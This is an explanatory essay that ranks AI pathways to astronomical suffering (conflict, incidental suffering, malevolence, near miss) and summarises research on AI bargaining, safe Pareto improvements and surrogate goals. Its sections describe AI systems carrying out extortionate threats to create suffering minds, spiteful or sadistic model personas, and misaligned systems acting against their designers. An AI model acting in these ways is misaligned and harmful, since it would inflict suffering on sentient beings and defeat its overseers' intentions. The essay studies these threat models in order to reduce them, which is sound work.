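# Which causes of astronomical suffering matter most: conflict between AI systems compared with indifference, malevolence and near-miss alignment

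## The four pathways and what it means to rank them

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that causes suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The concern rests on two developments that may never happen. Civilisation might spread through space and grow far beyond Earth's present population, and many of its members might be digital minds, which run on computers. DiGiovanni notes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that it is philosophically controversial whether such minds could suffer. Advanced AI could help bring about both developments. An AI that controlled large resources would also have reason to protect its goals from later change, so any suffering those goals allowed might last a very long time.

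Researchers mostly discuss four pathways from AI to such an outcome. Powerful AI systems with different goals could fail to agree and then carry out threats against each other (conflict). An AI could cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing something else (incidental suffering). Cruel people could gain control of AI and use it to hurt others (malevolence). Designers could almost succeed in giving an AI human values but make a small error that leaves the world worse off than if they had never tried (near miss).

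Two small organisations publish much of the work on these questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a London charity that studies how to reduce s-risks from advanced AI. It began as a project of the Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation, according to its *Transparency* page. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a think tank founded by Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann, states in *How can we best reduce suffering?* that its mission is to reduce severe suffering among all sentient beings, with particular attention to worst cases from AI or expansion into space.

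Much of this work starts from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views whose core claim, according to the *Suffering-focused ethics (SFE) FAQ*, is that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. This claim leaves open whether most lives contain more suffering or more happiness. Some versions give suffering a heavier but finite weight, while others hold that no amount of good can make up for an increase in the most intense suffering. Someone who rejects all of these views can still compare the pathways, because the comparison weighs suffering only against other suffering. The moral view mostly changes how much the answer matters relative to other aims, such as preventing human extinction.

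### Two definitions of s-risk

The older definition of an s-risk used an absolute threshold. In CLR's *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk, Max Daniel defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering throughout the cosmos, in an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". That wording still appears in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. CLR has since adopted a relative threshold. In the current version of its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), the amount must be "significant relative to expected future suffering", where only suffering that people can still influence counts.

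The two definitions can classify the same future differently. For example, a civilisation might fill a galaxy and spend 0.01% of its computation on programs that suffer, perhaps nature simulations or extremely realistic video games. Even that small share could contain far more suffering than Earth's whole history, so the older definition would count it. The later definition first requires a forecast of future suffering. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a forecaster sees a 1% chance of a future in which half of all computation goes to suffering minds. That possibility alone adds the equivalent of 0.5% of computation to the suffering the forecaster expects, fifty times as much as the 0.01%. The 0.01% may well look insignificant by comparison, in which case the later definition would not count it.

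Whether an event counts as an s-risk depends on how its suffering compares with other suffering, not on how much happiness exists alongside it. CLR gives the example of an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, and calls it an s-risk even though there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. A drawback of this relative bar is that two people with different forecasts can disagree about whether an event qualifies even when they agree on every detail of the event.

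How likely s-risks are depends heavily on how bad an outcome must be to count as one. In *S-risks*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours considers some future suffering very likely, potentially on a scale vastly beyond anything Earth has seen, but guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction. The choice of bar probably affects the ranking too. A low bar includes many futures in which a small share of resources causes suffering as a by-product. If the bar is raised, a larger share of the remaining futures will be ones in which something steers large resources towards suffering, or in which the by-product is enormous.

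### Where the pathways sit in Baumann's typology

The usual map of the subject comes from Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, who sorts s-risks by mechanism. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to create a great deal of suffering. The agents responsible either don't care, or would like a painless method and won't pay for it. Factory farming works this way, though Baumann does not call it an s-risk, since for him the term requires suffering several orders of magnitude above today's. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes harm on purpose. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent at all: wild animals on many planets, say, enduring the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure on Earth. (If humans carried the wildlife there, the result would count as incidental.)

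Baumann worries less about natural s-risks than about the other kinds. Nobody has observed alien life, so there is little evidence that natural suffering is common in the universe, and he sees little reason to expect nature to produce a new source of suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni is less reassured, because a lack of visible civilisations does not rule out sentient animals on the potentially billions of habitable planets in the Milky Way. AI does not cause natural s-risks, so a comparison of AI pathways can leave them aside.

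That leaves the incidental and agential classes. DiGiovanni groups conflict, malevolence and near miss together as agential, which hides how little their agents have in common. The pathways are easiest to tell apart by what the responsible agent wants.

In conflict, an agent threatens or causes suffering to gain leverage. When two AI systems compete for the same resources and one cares about the welfare of sentient beings, the other can threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless its rival gives way. If the rival refuses and the other system carries out its threat, the suffering happens although neither side valued it, and both end up worse off than they would have been under a compromise. Daniel illustrates the motive, on a small scale, with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A man wants Greta, a human mind uploaded to a computer, to run her owner's smart home.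 When she refuses, he speeds up her time until a few seconds for him are months of solitary confinement for her. He does this only to make her comply and places no value on her suffering in itself.

Incidental suffering arises when an agent pursues a goal unrelated to suffering. Daniel uses the familiar example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might run simulations containing sentient beings to learn more about paperclip production or to estimate the chance that aliens will interfere. It might also create worker programs that learn through pain, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate. Humans could also cause such suffering without a runaway AI. If the first digital minds able to suffer cannot communicate in language, their makers might hurt very large numbers of them without noticing.

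The malevolent pathway is the only one in which somebody wants the suffering itself. A dictator with strong sadistic traits might use AI to secure permanent rule and then torment digital or biological subjects for as long as that rule lasted. Malevolence here means a disposition to harm others, which psychologists link to sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Because these traits tend to occur together, DiGiovanni suggests that people who want to increase suffering may also be unusually manipulative and drawn to power. Vengeance and hatred of outsiders are related motives, although a vengeful ruler wants particular people to suffer and may be indifferent or even kind to the rest. The malevolent agent could also be an AI. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* studies how language models develop traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. CLR has added this concern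 to its earlier focus on conflict.

A near-miss AI pursues a distorted version of what humans value. An essay on Reducing Suffering, researcher Brian Tomasik's website, describes a case in which people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The agential label fits this case badly because the suffering is a by-product of the AI's failed attempt to make happy minds. The label does fit the essay's other case, a sign flip, in which an error leads the AI to minimise the values its designers told it to maximise.

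How cases are classified affects the ranking, because a ranking adds up what falls under each heading. Moving the misconfigured minds from near miss to incidental suffering, for example, changes both totals. Authors also draw the class boundaries differently. 80,000 Hours lists indifference to other groups among the motives behind agential s-risks, whereas Baumann puts indifferent agents under incidental suffering. Baumann also observes that extreme conflict tends to strengthen sadism, tribalism and the wish for revenge, so one catastrophe could belong to both conflict and malevolence.

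Other classifications draw different distinctions. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* distinguishes human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI that is misaligned, and uncontrolled AI that is aligned with flawed values. An AI that faithfully copied humanity's present neglect of animals would belong to the third group. Under Baumann's scheme, the suffering it caused would be incidental, a label that doesn't indicate whether the AI was successfully aligned, in the sense of pursuing what its designers intended.

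### Two questions a ranking can answer

To ask which pathway matters most may be to ask where most of the expected suffering lies. The calculation takes every outcome to which a pathway could lead, multiplies the amount of suffering in that outcome by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected suffering = (probability of outcome 1 × suffering in outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × suffering in outcome 2) + …

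Suppose one pathway has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 10<sup>27</sup> units of suffering and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10<sup>30</sup>. (The figures and the unit are invented.) The expected suffering is 10<sup>26</sup> units for the first and 10<sup>27</sup> for the second, so the second ranks higher by a factor of ten despite being less likely. This calculation assumes that amounts of suffering can be added together, including mild and extreme suffering, which some suffering-focused views deny.

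Some of the apparent difference between the pathways may also come from how broadly researchers have defined them. CLR points out that every specific scenario for astronomical suffering may be improbable while the chance that at least one of them happens is fairly high. Twenty independent scenarios with a probability of 1% each give about an 18% chance of at least one. Incidental suffering covers many scenarios (Baumann's list alone includes economic production, scientific experiments, simulations and violent entertainment), while the sign flip is a single kind of error.

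A donor or researcher choosing a project needs to know something different, which is where an extra unit of effort would avert the most suffering. The size of the risk is only one factor in that. Daniel calls this argument flawed: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. The first premise fails because "worst" covers only how many beings a risk would affect and how badly. A risk could be the worst in that sense and still have a probability of zero or be impossible to reduce. The same reasoning applies when comparing one pathway with another.

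Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, usually break the question into three factors. Importance is the expected suffering on a pathway. Tractability is the share of that suffering that a given percentage increase in effort would prevent. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that one more person or pound represents, which is higher when fewer people already work on the problem. Multiplying the three gives the suffering that the extra person or pound would avert. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. A newcomer adds 2% to the total effort in a field of 50, compared with 0.02% in a field of 5,000.

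Counting s-risk researchers can make a problem look more neglected than it is, because people also do work that reduces s-risks for other reasons. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarisation. Reducing it arguably reduces s-risks, but plenty of people already work on it because they want better government.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose conflict accounts for ten times as much expected suffering as malevolence, but one more researcher could prevent a millionth of the suffering from conflict or a ten-thousandth of that from malevolence. Conflict would be the larger problem, but the researcher would avert ten times as much suffering by working on malevolence. With other numbers, working on conflict would be better, and nobody knows the real numbers. Baumann ends his typology by listing both questions as work still to be done, and describes his scenarios as informed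 guesses. CLR writes in its persona agenda that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely. No s-risk has ever happened, so researchers can't estimate probabilities from past frequencies. They have arguments about mechanisms, a few probability estimates based on personal judgement, and observations of smaller things such as wars, factory farms, cruel rulers and the behaviour of present AI systems.

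## The case for putting conflict first

CLR has made the fullest case for this ranking. In December 2019 it published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems, under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, from which it grew. CLR believed that s-risks from conflict were among the most important, tractable and neglected s-risks. It singled out strategic threats, in which one side commits that, unless the other gives way, it will do something the other considers bad. It wrote that such threats against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cited the Cold War as a precedent, when strategic threats put civilisation in serious danger.

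"Among the largest" allows that other pathways may be just as large. Jesse Clifton's 2021 overview of this research for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) makes a broader claim, placing "several agential s-risks", a class that includes malevolence, among the largest in expectation. Conflict was also never CLR's only concern. Its 2020 list *Priority areas* opens with conflict between AI systems but also includes malevolent people in positions of power. CLR has since added a notice that the list no longer reflects its current work, which extends to malicious traits in language models.

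A threat can cause suffering that neither side values if it is carried out, and it can do damage even when the target gives in. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine that Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does, hands over resources. If Bob gives in, Alice spends the resources on things he considers worthless, and he would still rather she had never been involved.

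Unlike harms that arise as by-products, threats also tend towards severe harm, because a threatener gains most from whatever hurts the target most with the resources available. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, on many moral views executed threats could destroy most of the future's value even if they used only a small fraction of all resources. One reason is that some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the possibility that such threats leave the future "worse than nothing".

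Threats to cause suffering work only against someone who cares about suffering. If one AI wanted only paperclips and its rival wanted only stamps, they would threaten each other's factories, and any suffering in their war would be incidental.

### Why intelligent agents might still fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton calls a conflict "costly" if every agent involved would prefer some other possible outcome. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities or better.) The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states end up in such conflicts, and Clifton builds on his answers to explain why intelligent agents might.

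The 2021 overview lists five causes of conflict: uncertainty about the other side's resolve or strength, inability to commit to an agreement, misread actions, incompatible commitments, and lack of any motive to agree. The last could be a failure of alignment, but any of the other four could lead two AI systems to fight even if each faithfully served its own users.

An AI system that is unsure of its rival's resolve can rationally risk war. Suppose two systems dispute resources worth 100 units (the numbers are invented). System A could offer an even split, which B would certainly accept, or demand 80. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak and will give way, and a 20% chance that B is strong and will fight, which would leave A with 10 and B with 30. The expected value to A of demanding 80 is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66, compared with 50 for the even split. So A makes the demand, and one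 time in five this leads to a war that leaves both worse off than the even split.

A has reasoned correctly from the information it has. A strong B would want to tell A that it is strong, but a weak B would make the same claim, so A can't rely on it. B might even start a damaging fight just to prove its resolve.

AI systems may have better ways than states do to prove things like their willingness to fight. Clifton suggests that each side could let the other inspect a copy of its system. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, the copies could inspect one another and report only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. But a complex system's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a rival could learn it only by running expensive simulations. The rival might also be unable to tell whether the information was genuine.

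Inability to commit can lead to conflict even when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose A expects B to become much stronger within a year. Both would prefer a peaceful division now, but B can't bind its stronger future self to respect it, so A has a reason to attack while it can still win. The Effective Altruism Foundation confirmed, in reply to a reader of its agenda, that this problem remains even when the two sides can divide the stakes as finely as they like. Better forecasting doesn't help either, because A would only see more clearly what it stands to lose by waiting.

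A binding contract would help AI systems avoid conflict, and they might make one by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton worries that early systems might be able to start a destructive war well before they can design a trustworthy successor. Even a system that could design one might fall behind its rivals if it took the time.

Agents can also misread each other's actions. Many agreements hold only because each side will punish a breach, and a false alarm can set off the punishment. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be a false alarm. Better sensors would reduce such errors, but a more capable rival is also better at hiding what it does. An agent can't always ignore doubtful evidence, because others could then cheat whenever the evidence was doubtful.

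Incompatible commitments resemble the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, both will rationally drive straight on and crash. More intelligence improves each driver's estimate of the other, but it can't make that estimate certain when the other is just as intelligent, is making the same calculation and has reasons to hide the result. Two agents with the same evidence may also start from different assumptions about each other, so one might make a serious threat that the other dismisses as a bluff.

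The Center on Long-Term Risk overview includes some experimental evidence on this from very simple games. In one, Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Julian Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a repeated version with LOLA, a learning algorithm in which each agent takes account of how the other learns. They then paired agents from separate training runs to imitate AI systems from different developers. The pairs often reached outcomes that were worse for both agents than another available outcome. This problem did not arise with the same algorithm in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate.

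The agents in the concert game have trouble cooperating because they disagree about which of two good ways to cooperate is better. Most real bargaining has this feature. But the agents were tiny compared with present AI systems and couldn't discuss the choice, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often powerful systems would fail to cooperate. The researchers also found a partial remedy, in which agents learn several bargaining standards and then follow a procedure for choosing between them.

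The remaining cause is that an agent may not want to agree. Clifton describes two extremes. A purely spiteful agent acts to minimise whatever another agent values, and an unforgiving one would rather punish for ever than accept any settlement but its own. He thinks both are unlikely. Milder versions matter because they shrink the range of deals an agent prefers to war. In the invented dispute over 100 units, a strong B gets 30 from fighting and should accept any offer above that. If B also got satisfaction worth 15 units from A's losses, it would reject any offer below 45.

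### Two systems that each demand 60%

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example of incompatible commitments. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before seeing the other's commitment. The demands would then add up to 120%, and neither successor could back down.

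An escape clause might prevent conflict, but each system may decide that it is better off without one. Under such a clause, each system would demand 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. A system known to drop its demand in those circumstances would encourage its rivals to demand a lot.

Suppose each system locks in its demand with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and the conflict that follows costs 100 units. (These numbers are invented too.) The expected loss is

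0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9 units.

One way to reduce the loss is to make the systems less likely to lock in high demands. But a system that moderated its demands while others didn't would lose bargaining power. DiGiovanni's agenda instead concerns safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. The versions that interest CLR most leave the demands unchanged and reduce the damage if they clash. If such a change reduced the loss from a conflict from 100 units to 10, the expected loss would fall to 0.3 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.9 units.

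The formal definition is short. Let p be the strategies that the agents would otherwise use, and let f be a change that turns them into new strategies, f(p). Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in the range under consideration,

payoff to agent i under f(p) ≥ payoff to agent i under p, for every agent i.

Because this holds for every p, the agents don't have to predict how the bargaining will go. They also don't have to agree on a fair split, which the agents in the concert game failed to do.

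DiGiovanni illustrates one kind, renegotiation, with two agents that are deciding which values to give a successor AI. A insists on a 50% share, while B insists on 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under renegotiation, both keep these demands, but each adds a clause that applies only if the other has one too. Under this clause, if the demands clash, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices. They would still fight, but both prefer that to the device being used. They could go further and agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

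Surrogate goals, an idea that Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed at CLR, deal with threats more directly. Designers give an AI an additional, otherwise unimportant goal, such as preventing anyone from pressing a harmless button. The AI has to be just as likely to give in to a threat to press the button as to an equally credible threat against the things it was built to protect. A threatener then gains as much by threatening to press the button, and will prefer to do so if pressing it is slightly easier than carrying out the original threat. Carrying out the new threat causes no suffering, even if bargaining fails.

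### Why agents might not adopt the improvement

Agents may not all agree to a change that would benefit all of them. An agent that expects conflict to do little harm also has less reason to avoid it. If both systems in the example used the improvement and each became twice as likely to lock in its demand, the expected loss would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6 units, still below the original 9. But if one system counts on the improvement and doubles its probability, while the other refuses to take part and stays at 0.3, a conflict causes the full loss of 100 units. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18 units, twice what it was at the start.

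For this reason, agents may take part only if they are confident that the others won't raise their demands. DiGiovanni describes two ways to make that condition precise. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. For example, an agent might demand 60% whether or not its rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. That agent meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the foreknowledge condition is necessary.

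Agents may also disagree about which improvement to use, which recreates the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, each agent will prefer to use the same improvement, and none will end up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. One condition is that the agents commit independently of each other, although DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument seems to hold without it. Another is that agents don't expect those who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part.

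Verification may be harder to achieve. In the 2024 result, each agent can check exactly how the other's commitment would have responded to commitments that nobody made. Without such checks, an agent might worry that its willingness to soften conflict was encouraging its rival to demand more. Surrogate goals might need less verification if a rival could simply confirm the change of goal. But they arguably work only if the AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

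Developers could close off the option by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that, as a sensible protection against misalignment, forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for surrogate goals, limited to cases where the AI can't reach any humans, would have kept the option open at little risk. Current models may not spot such problems unaided. DiGiovanni reports CLR's informal impression that they are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. CLR plans to measure this properly.

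### Whether the problem is tractable and neglected

The argument for tractability in the 2021 overview is that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else we want from AI. DiGiovanni similarly argues that, for s-risks in general, avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than solving alignment completely.

Clifton raises two objections to his own argument. First, the best way to prevent catastrophic conflict might be to work on alignment and cooperation in general, even if conflict is only a small part of those problems. Second, some of the work on conflict aims to make AI systems less dangerous to each other after alignment has failed. Influencing a system that already acts against its designers' intentions may be harder than lowering the chance that it does so. He concludes only that, since so few people have tried the direct approach,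 we would learn a lot by trying it. This is a good reason to start such research, but it gives little indication of how much suffering the research would prevent.

Well-meant work could also make things worse. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out conditions that such work must meet to be useful. In his part of that series, Clifton warns against assuming that more credible commitments bring more peace. Perfect credibility and disclosure might remove some causes of conflict, but a partial improvement could encourage agents to threaten more often and so increase the total damage. Greater credibility also makes incompatible commitments harder to undo. The safe Pareto improvement is attractive partly because it avoids this problem, at least if nobody changes their demands in anticipation.

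On neglectedness, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) found in its overview that very little technical work outside CLR aimed to prevent the kinds of misalignment that lead to large amounts of suffering, and it expected this to continue. It also found little work, compared with alignment, on cooperation failures between AI systems that each serve their own users, though interest was growing. Four years later, Moorhouse and MacAskill still described public writing on threats as very limited. They add that learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely, so people who study them are reluctant to publish. There may therefore be more research than has been made public.

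Neglect is a better argument for prioritising conflict over mainstream alignment than for prioritising it over the other s-risk pathways. The s-risk field is tiny, and one of its main organisations focused on conflict for years, so conflict may well be the least neglected of the four pathways. But work on preventing conflict also has value for people who don't give suffering special weight. Clifton points out that conflict could destroy civilisation, make other catastrophes more likely, or waste so many resources that the future falls far short of what it could be.

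### Could capable AI systems solve the problem themselves?

Perhaps superintelligent systems would rarely fight because they would be very good at making deals. *Convergence and Compromise* describes how each party could have an enormous number of AI delegates with plenty of time to look for arrangements that benefit everyone. In its account, making a deal would use up only a tiny fraction of what the parties gained from it. Even if most people cared little about digital minds, the few who did could secure much better treatment for them by giving up little in return.

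Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think binding deals settle the matter, because a party that can bind itself to a deal may also be able to bind itself to a threat. Laws against threats might help, but the two doubt that every group would accept such laws or that the laws would last. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

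Clifton accepts that cooperation is often useful and that superintelligent agents will often find a way to cooperate, but he is concerned with the cases where they don't. However good agents become at proving things to each other, they will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They could prepare for this with a series of fallback procedures, each of which applies if the one before it ends in a clash, but somebody has to set these up before the clash happens.

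A related objection is that researchers should leave the problem to future AI assistants. If humans first build assistants that are aligned and very capable, the argument goes, those assistants will be far better than present researchers at designing systems that cooperate, so work today should go into aligning them. Clifton agrees that people with such assistants would be better placed, but gives several reasons to start now. The most basic is that alignment may fail early, leaving no trustworthy assistants to take over the work. Developers might also jump straight to very powerful systems, perhaps under competitive pressure, and human researchers would then have little help. Or the assistants might arrive when events are moving too fast for anyone to stop and study bargaining.

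Even successfully aligned assistants would have to bargain with each other over the design of the next generation, and mistakes at that stage could lock in bad behaviour later. This seems to be the strongest reply, because it grants the optimist's assumption that alignment succeeds. It also narrows the job for present researchers, who wouldn't need a complete theory of bargaining, only enough understanding to keep early systems from making catastrophic commitments before thinking them through. The reply about early failure of alignment is weaker, given Clifton's own doubt about whether anyone can steer a misaligned system.

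DiGiovanni concedes even more to the optimists. He writes that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without CLR's help. But he considers this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", and thinks the stakes justify work on the remaining risk. Someone who accepts both points can expect most disputes between powerful AI systems to end well and still put conflict first. The ranking then depends on how small the remaining risk is and how much suffering it involves, and neither is known.

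An alignment researcher outside CLR accepted part of its case in a comment on its 2019 agenda for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. The researcher argued that an AI without moral concern would have little reason to prefer that humans suffer rather than not exist, and that there was little reason to expect an AI that actively wanted suffering. That left conflict and threats being carried out as the most plausible path to s-risks. But the researcher thought an AI that didn't care about people was a more likely failure, and one that technical work could more easily prevent. The researcher therefore concluded that CLR's agenda made sense for someone who thinks s-risks are far worse than extinction, but that other safety research would probably do more good for someone who thinks they are worse, but not overwhelmingly worse.

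A reader objected that suffering created as a by-product, without any threats, could be enough to meet the older, absolute definition of an s-risk. The researcher agreed and limited the claim to the largest s-risks, in which agents deliberately use resources to create suffering on a wide scale.

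## The case for putting incidental suffering first

A threat produces astronomical suffering only if its target cares about suffering and bargaining then fails. Incidental suffering has fewer preconditions, since one powerful agent unwilling to sacrifice other goals to avoid it is enough. DiGiovanni points out that most of the goals an agent could have give no weight to suffering, and thinks that any given agent is unlikely to want it. If indifferent agents greatly outnumber cruel ones, incidental suffering could be the largest source of expected suffering even if it were typically much milder than deliberate harm.

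What people have already done is stronger evidence than a count of possible goals, which is weak by itself because developers don't pick an AI's goals at random.

### Factory farming and slavery as precedents

Since 1970 people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat. By 2020 the number had reached about 70 billion, while the human population had roughly doubled. DiGiovanni considers it plausible that factory farming accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, yet hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. New technology made their conditions worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outside some of the time so that the birds got enough vitamin D. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep them indoors for life, and antibiotics let farmers pack them closely together.

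Slavery is the other main precedent. Sotala and Gloor (2017) point out in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that advances in seafaring enabled the transatlantic trade, in which traders shipped close to 12 million Africans into slavery. DiGiovanni argues that slaveholders mostly did not intend the suffering they caused, apart from corporal punishment, and that societies permitted it because they gave the victims so little moral consideration.

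Neither analogy fits digital minds very well. Chickens could suffer long before anyone farmed them, and farmers have never been able to buy chickens that can't feel pain, but someone designing a digital worker may be able to make one that can't suffer. Factory farming therefore shows that people will tolerate a vast amount of suffering when the product already involves it, but it is weaker evidence that they would build suffering into a product that could work without it.

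The exception for corporal punishment is large in the case of slavery, because slaveholders used whipping, and the fear of it, to make people work. Much of the suffering was therefore a deliberate means to an end and would count as agential. But the analogy may understate the danger, because enslaved people could run away, revolt and tell others what had happened to them, while digital workers might be unable to do any of these things.

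### How by-products could reach a cosmic scale

Sotala and Gloor, building on work by Tomasik and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave an early academic account of how an indifferent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could cause suffering. The proposed mechanisms make different assumptions about consciousness, but all require more than consciousness alone. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, allows that conscious AI systems might not suffer. It also repeats the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that if they can, the total amount of suffering could explode, because people can copy such systems and run them at high speed.

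Digital workers are the nearest counterpart to farm animals and slaves. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement: a program tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Baumann reasons that learning may be more efficient with negative signals, because evolution uses pain, and that sufficiently complex learners of this kind might suffer.

Sotala and Gloor suggest why such workers might feel more pain than pleasure. They draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts flight, while positive emotions encourage open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. A superintelligence that wanted to stay in control would have much more use for workers with fixed responses to trouble than for workers who built up resources of their own.

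This mechanism assumes that some negative signals feel bad to the program that receives them. A minus sign can't be enough to make a signal costly to replace. Suppose a program works on a task that never ends, and values each reward at γ times the one before it, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the designer adds a constant c to every reward, the value of every possible strategy rises by the same amount:

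c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

The best strategy therefore stays the same, even if c is large enough to make every reward positive. Either this change would remove the suffering with almost no downside, or the suffering depends on something else in how the program handles the signal, which nobody has identified.

Suffering subroutines are parts of a larger system that resemble the pain processes in a brain closely enough to suffer themselves. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik defends the idea against an imaginary sceptic using global workspace theory. In this theory, many unconscious processes in the brain work on incoming information at once and form coalitions that compete for attention. The winning coalition broadcasts its message to the rest of the brain, and this broadcast is consciousness. The broadcast updates memories and inclinations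 to act, and the cycle repeats, perhaps ten times a second.

A large AI might repeat this pattern at many levels. To study string theory, for example, it could set up rival research teams and give more computing power to the ones with the best results. The programs within each team might compete similarly. The sceptic objects that all the parts of one AI serve the same goal, so competition between them would waste energy, and that exact mathematics might replace trial and error. Tomasik replies that evolutionary methods are widely useful and hard to replace, and that processes without competition might suffer too.

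He assumes that consciousness is a pattern of information processing and that fairly simple versions of the pattern count. By that standard, stock exchanges and news agencies might be slightly conscious. He thinks people should take this possibility seriously, but others will see it as a reason to doubt the theory. Stan Franklin, who helped lead work on a software model of the global workspace, described an earlier version of it as "functionally conscious" but not "phenomenally conscious", meaning that it had no felt experience. The number of suffering subroutines depends heavily on who is right. Sotala and Gloor note that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create huge numbers of them. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as Metzinger has argued, suffering subroutines may be much less common.

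An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, place them in various situations to study human psychology, and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". DiGiovanni explains that a civilisation might want this much detail because it improves forecasts, but the same detail could make the simulated creatures sentient. A simulation of how life evolves on other planets might include countless generations of animals that starve or are eaten by others. Removing their pain would take effort and could make the results less accurate. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, adds that hostile AI systems might simulate large numbers of battles to plan for war. The simulated soldiers could suffer even if the AI systems made peace.

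This argument assumes that a simulated creature feels pain if the simulation reproduces the right processes. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue will reject that. The argument also assumes that useful forecasts need that level of detail. Traffic planners forecast congestion without modelling drivers' neurons, and a superintelligence might find similar shortcuts for most of its questions.

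Sotala and Gloor observe that a player of present computer games may kill thousands of characters, so a popular game with sentient characters could have far more victims than players. But a game only needs characters who look hurt. Real suffering would occur only if designers found that a sentient mind was the easiest way to produce convincing behaviour, or if players wanted real pain. If players wanted the pain itself, the case would belong under malevolence.

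Spreading wildlife to other planets could cause astronomical suffering whether or not digital minds can suffer. Settlers might make other planets habitable or send out capsules containing simple organisms. DiGiovanni writes that if nobody protected the animals that evolved there, each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. This argument depends only on animals being able to suffer, and a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should count as able to feel pain.

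The potential scale is smaller, though. Tomasik notes that life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and computers that harnessed more of it could run far more minds. He also expects digital intelligence to arrive well before anyone could finish making a planet habitable, which would remove one practical reason to do so. Some people would still want to spread nature for its own sake.

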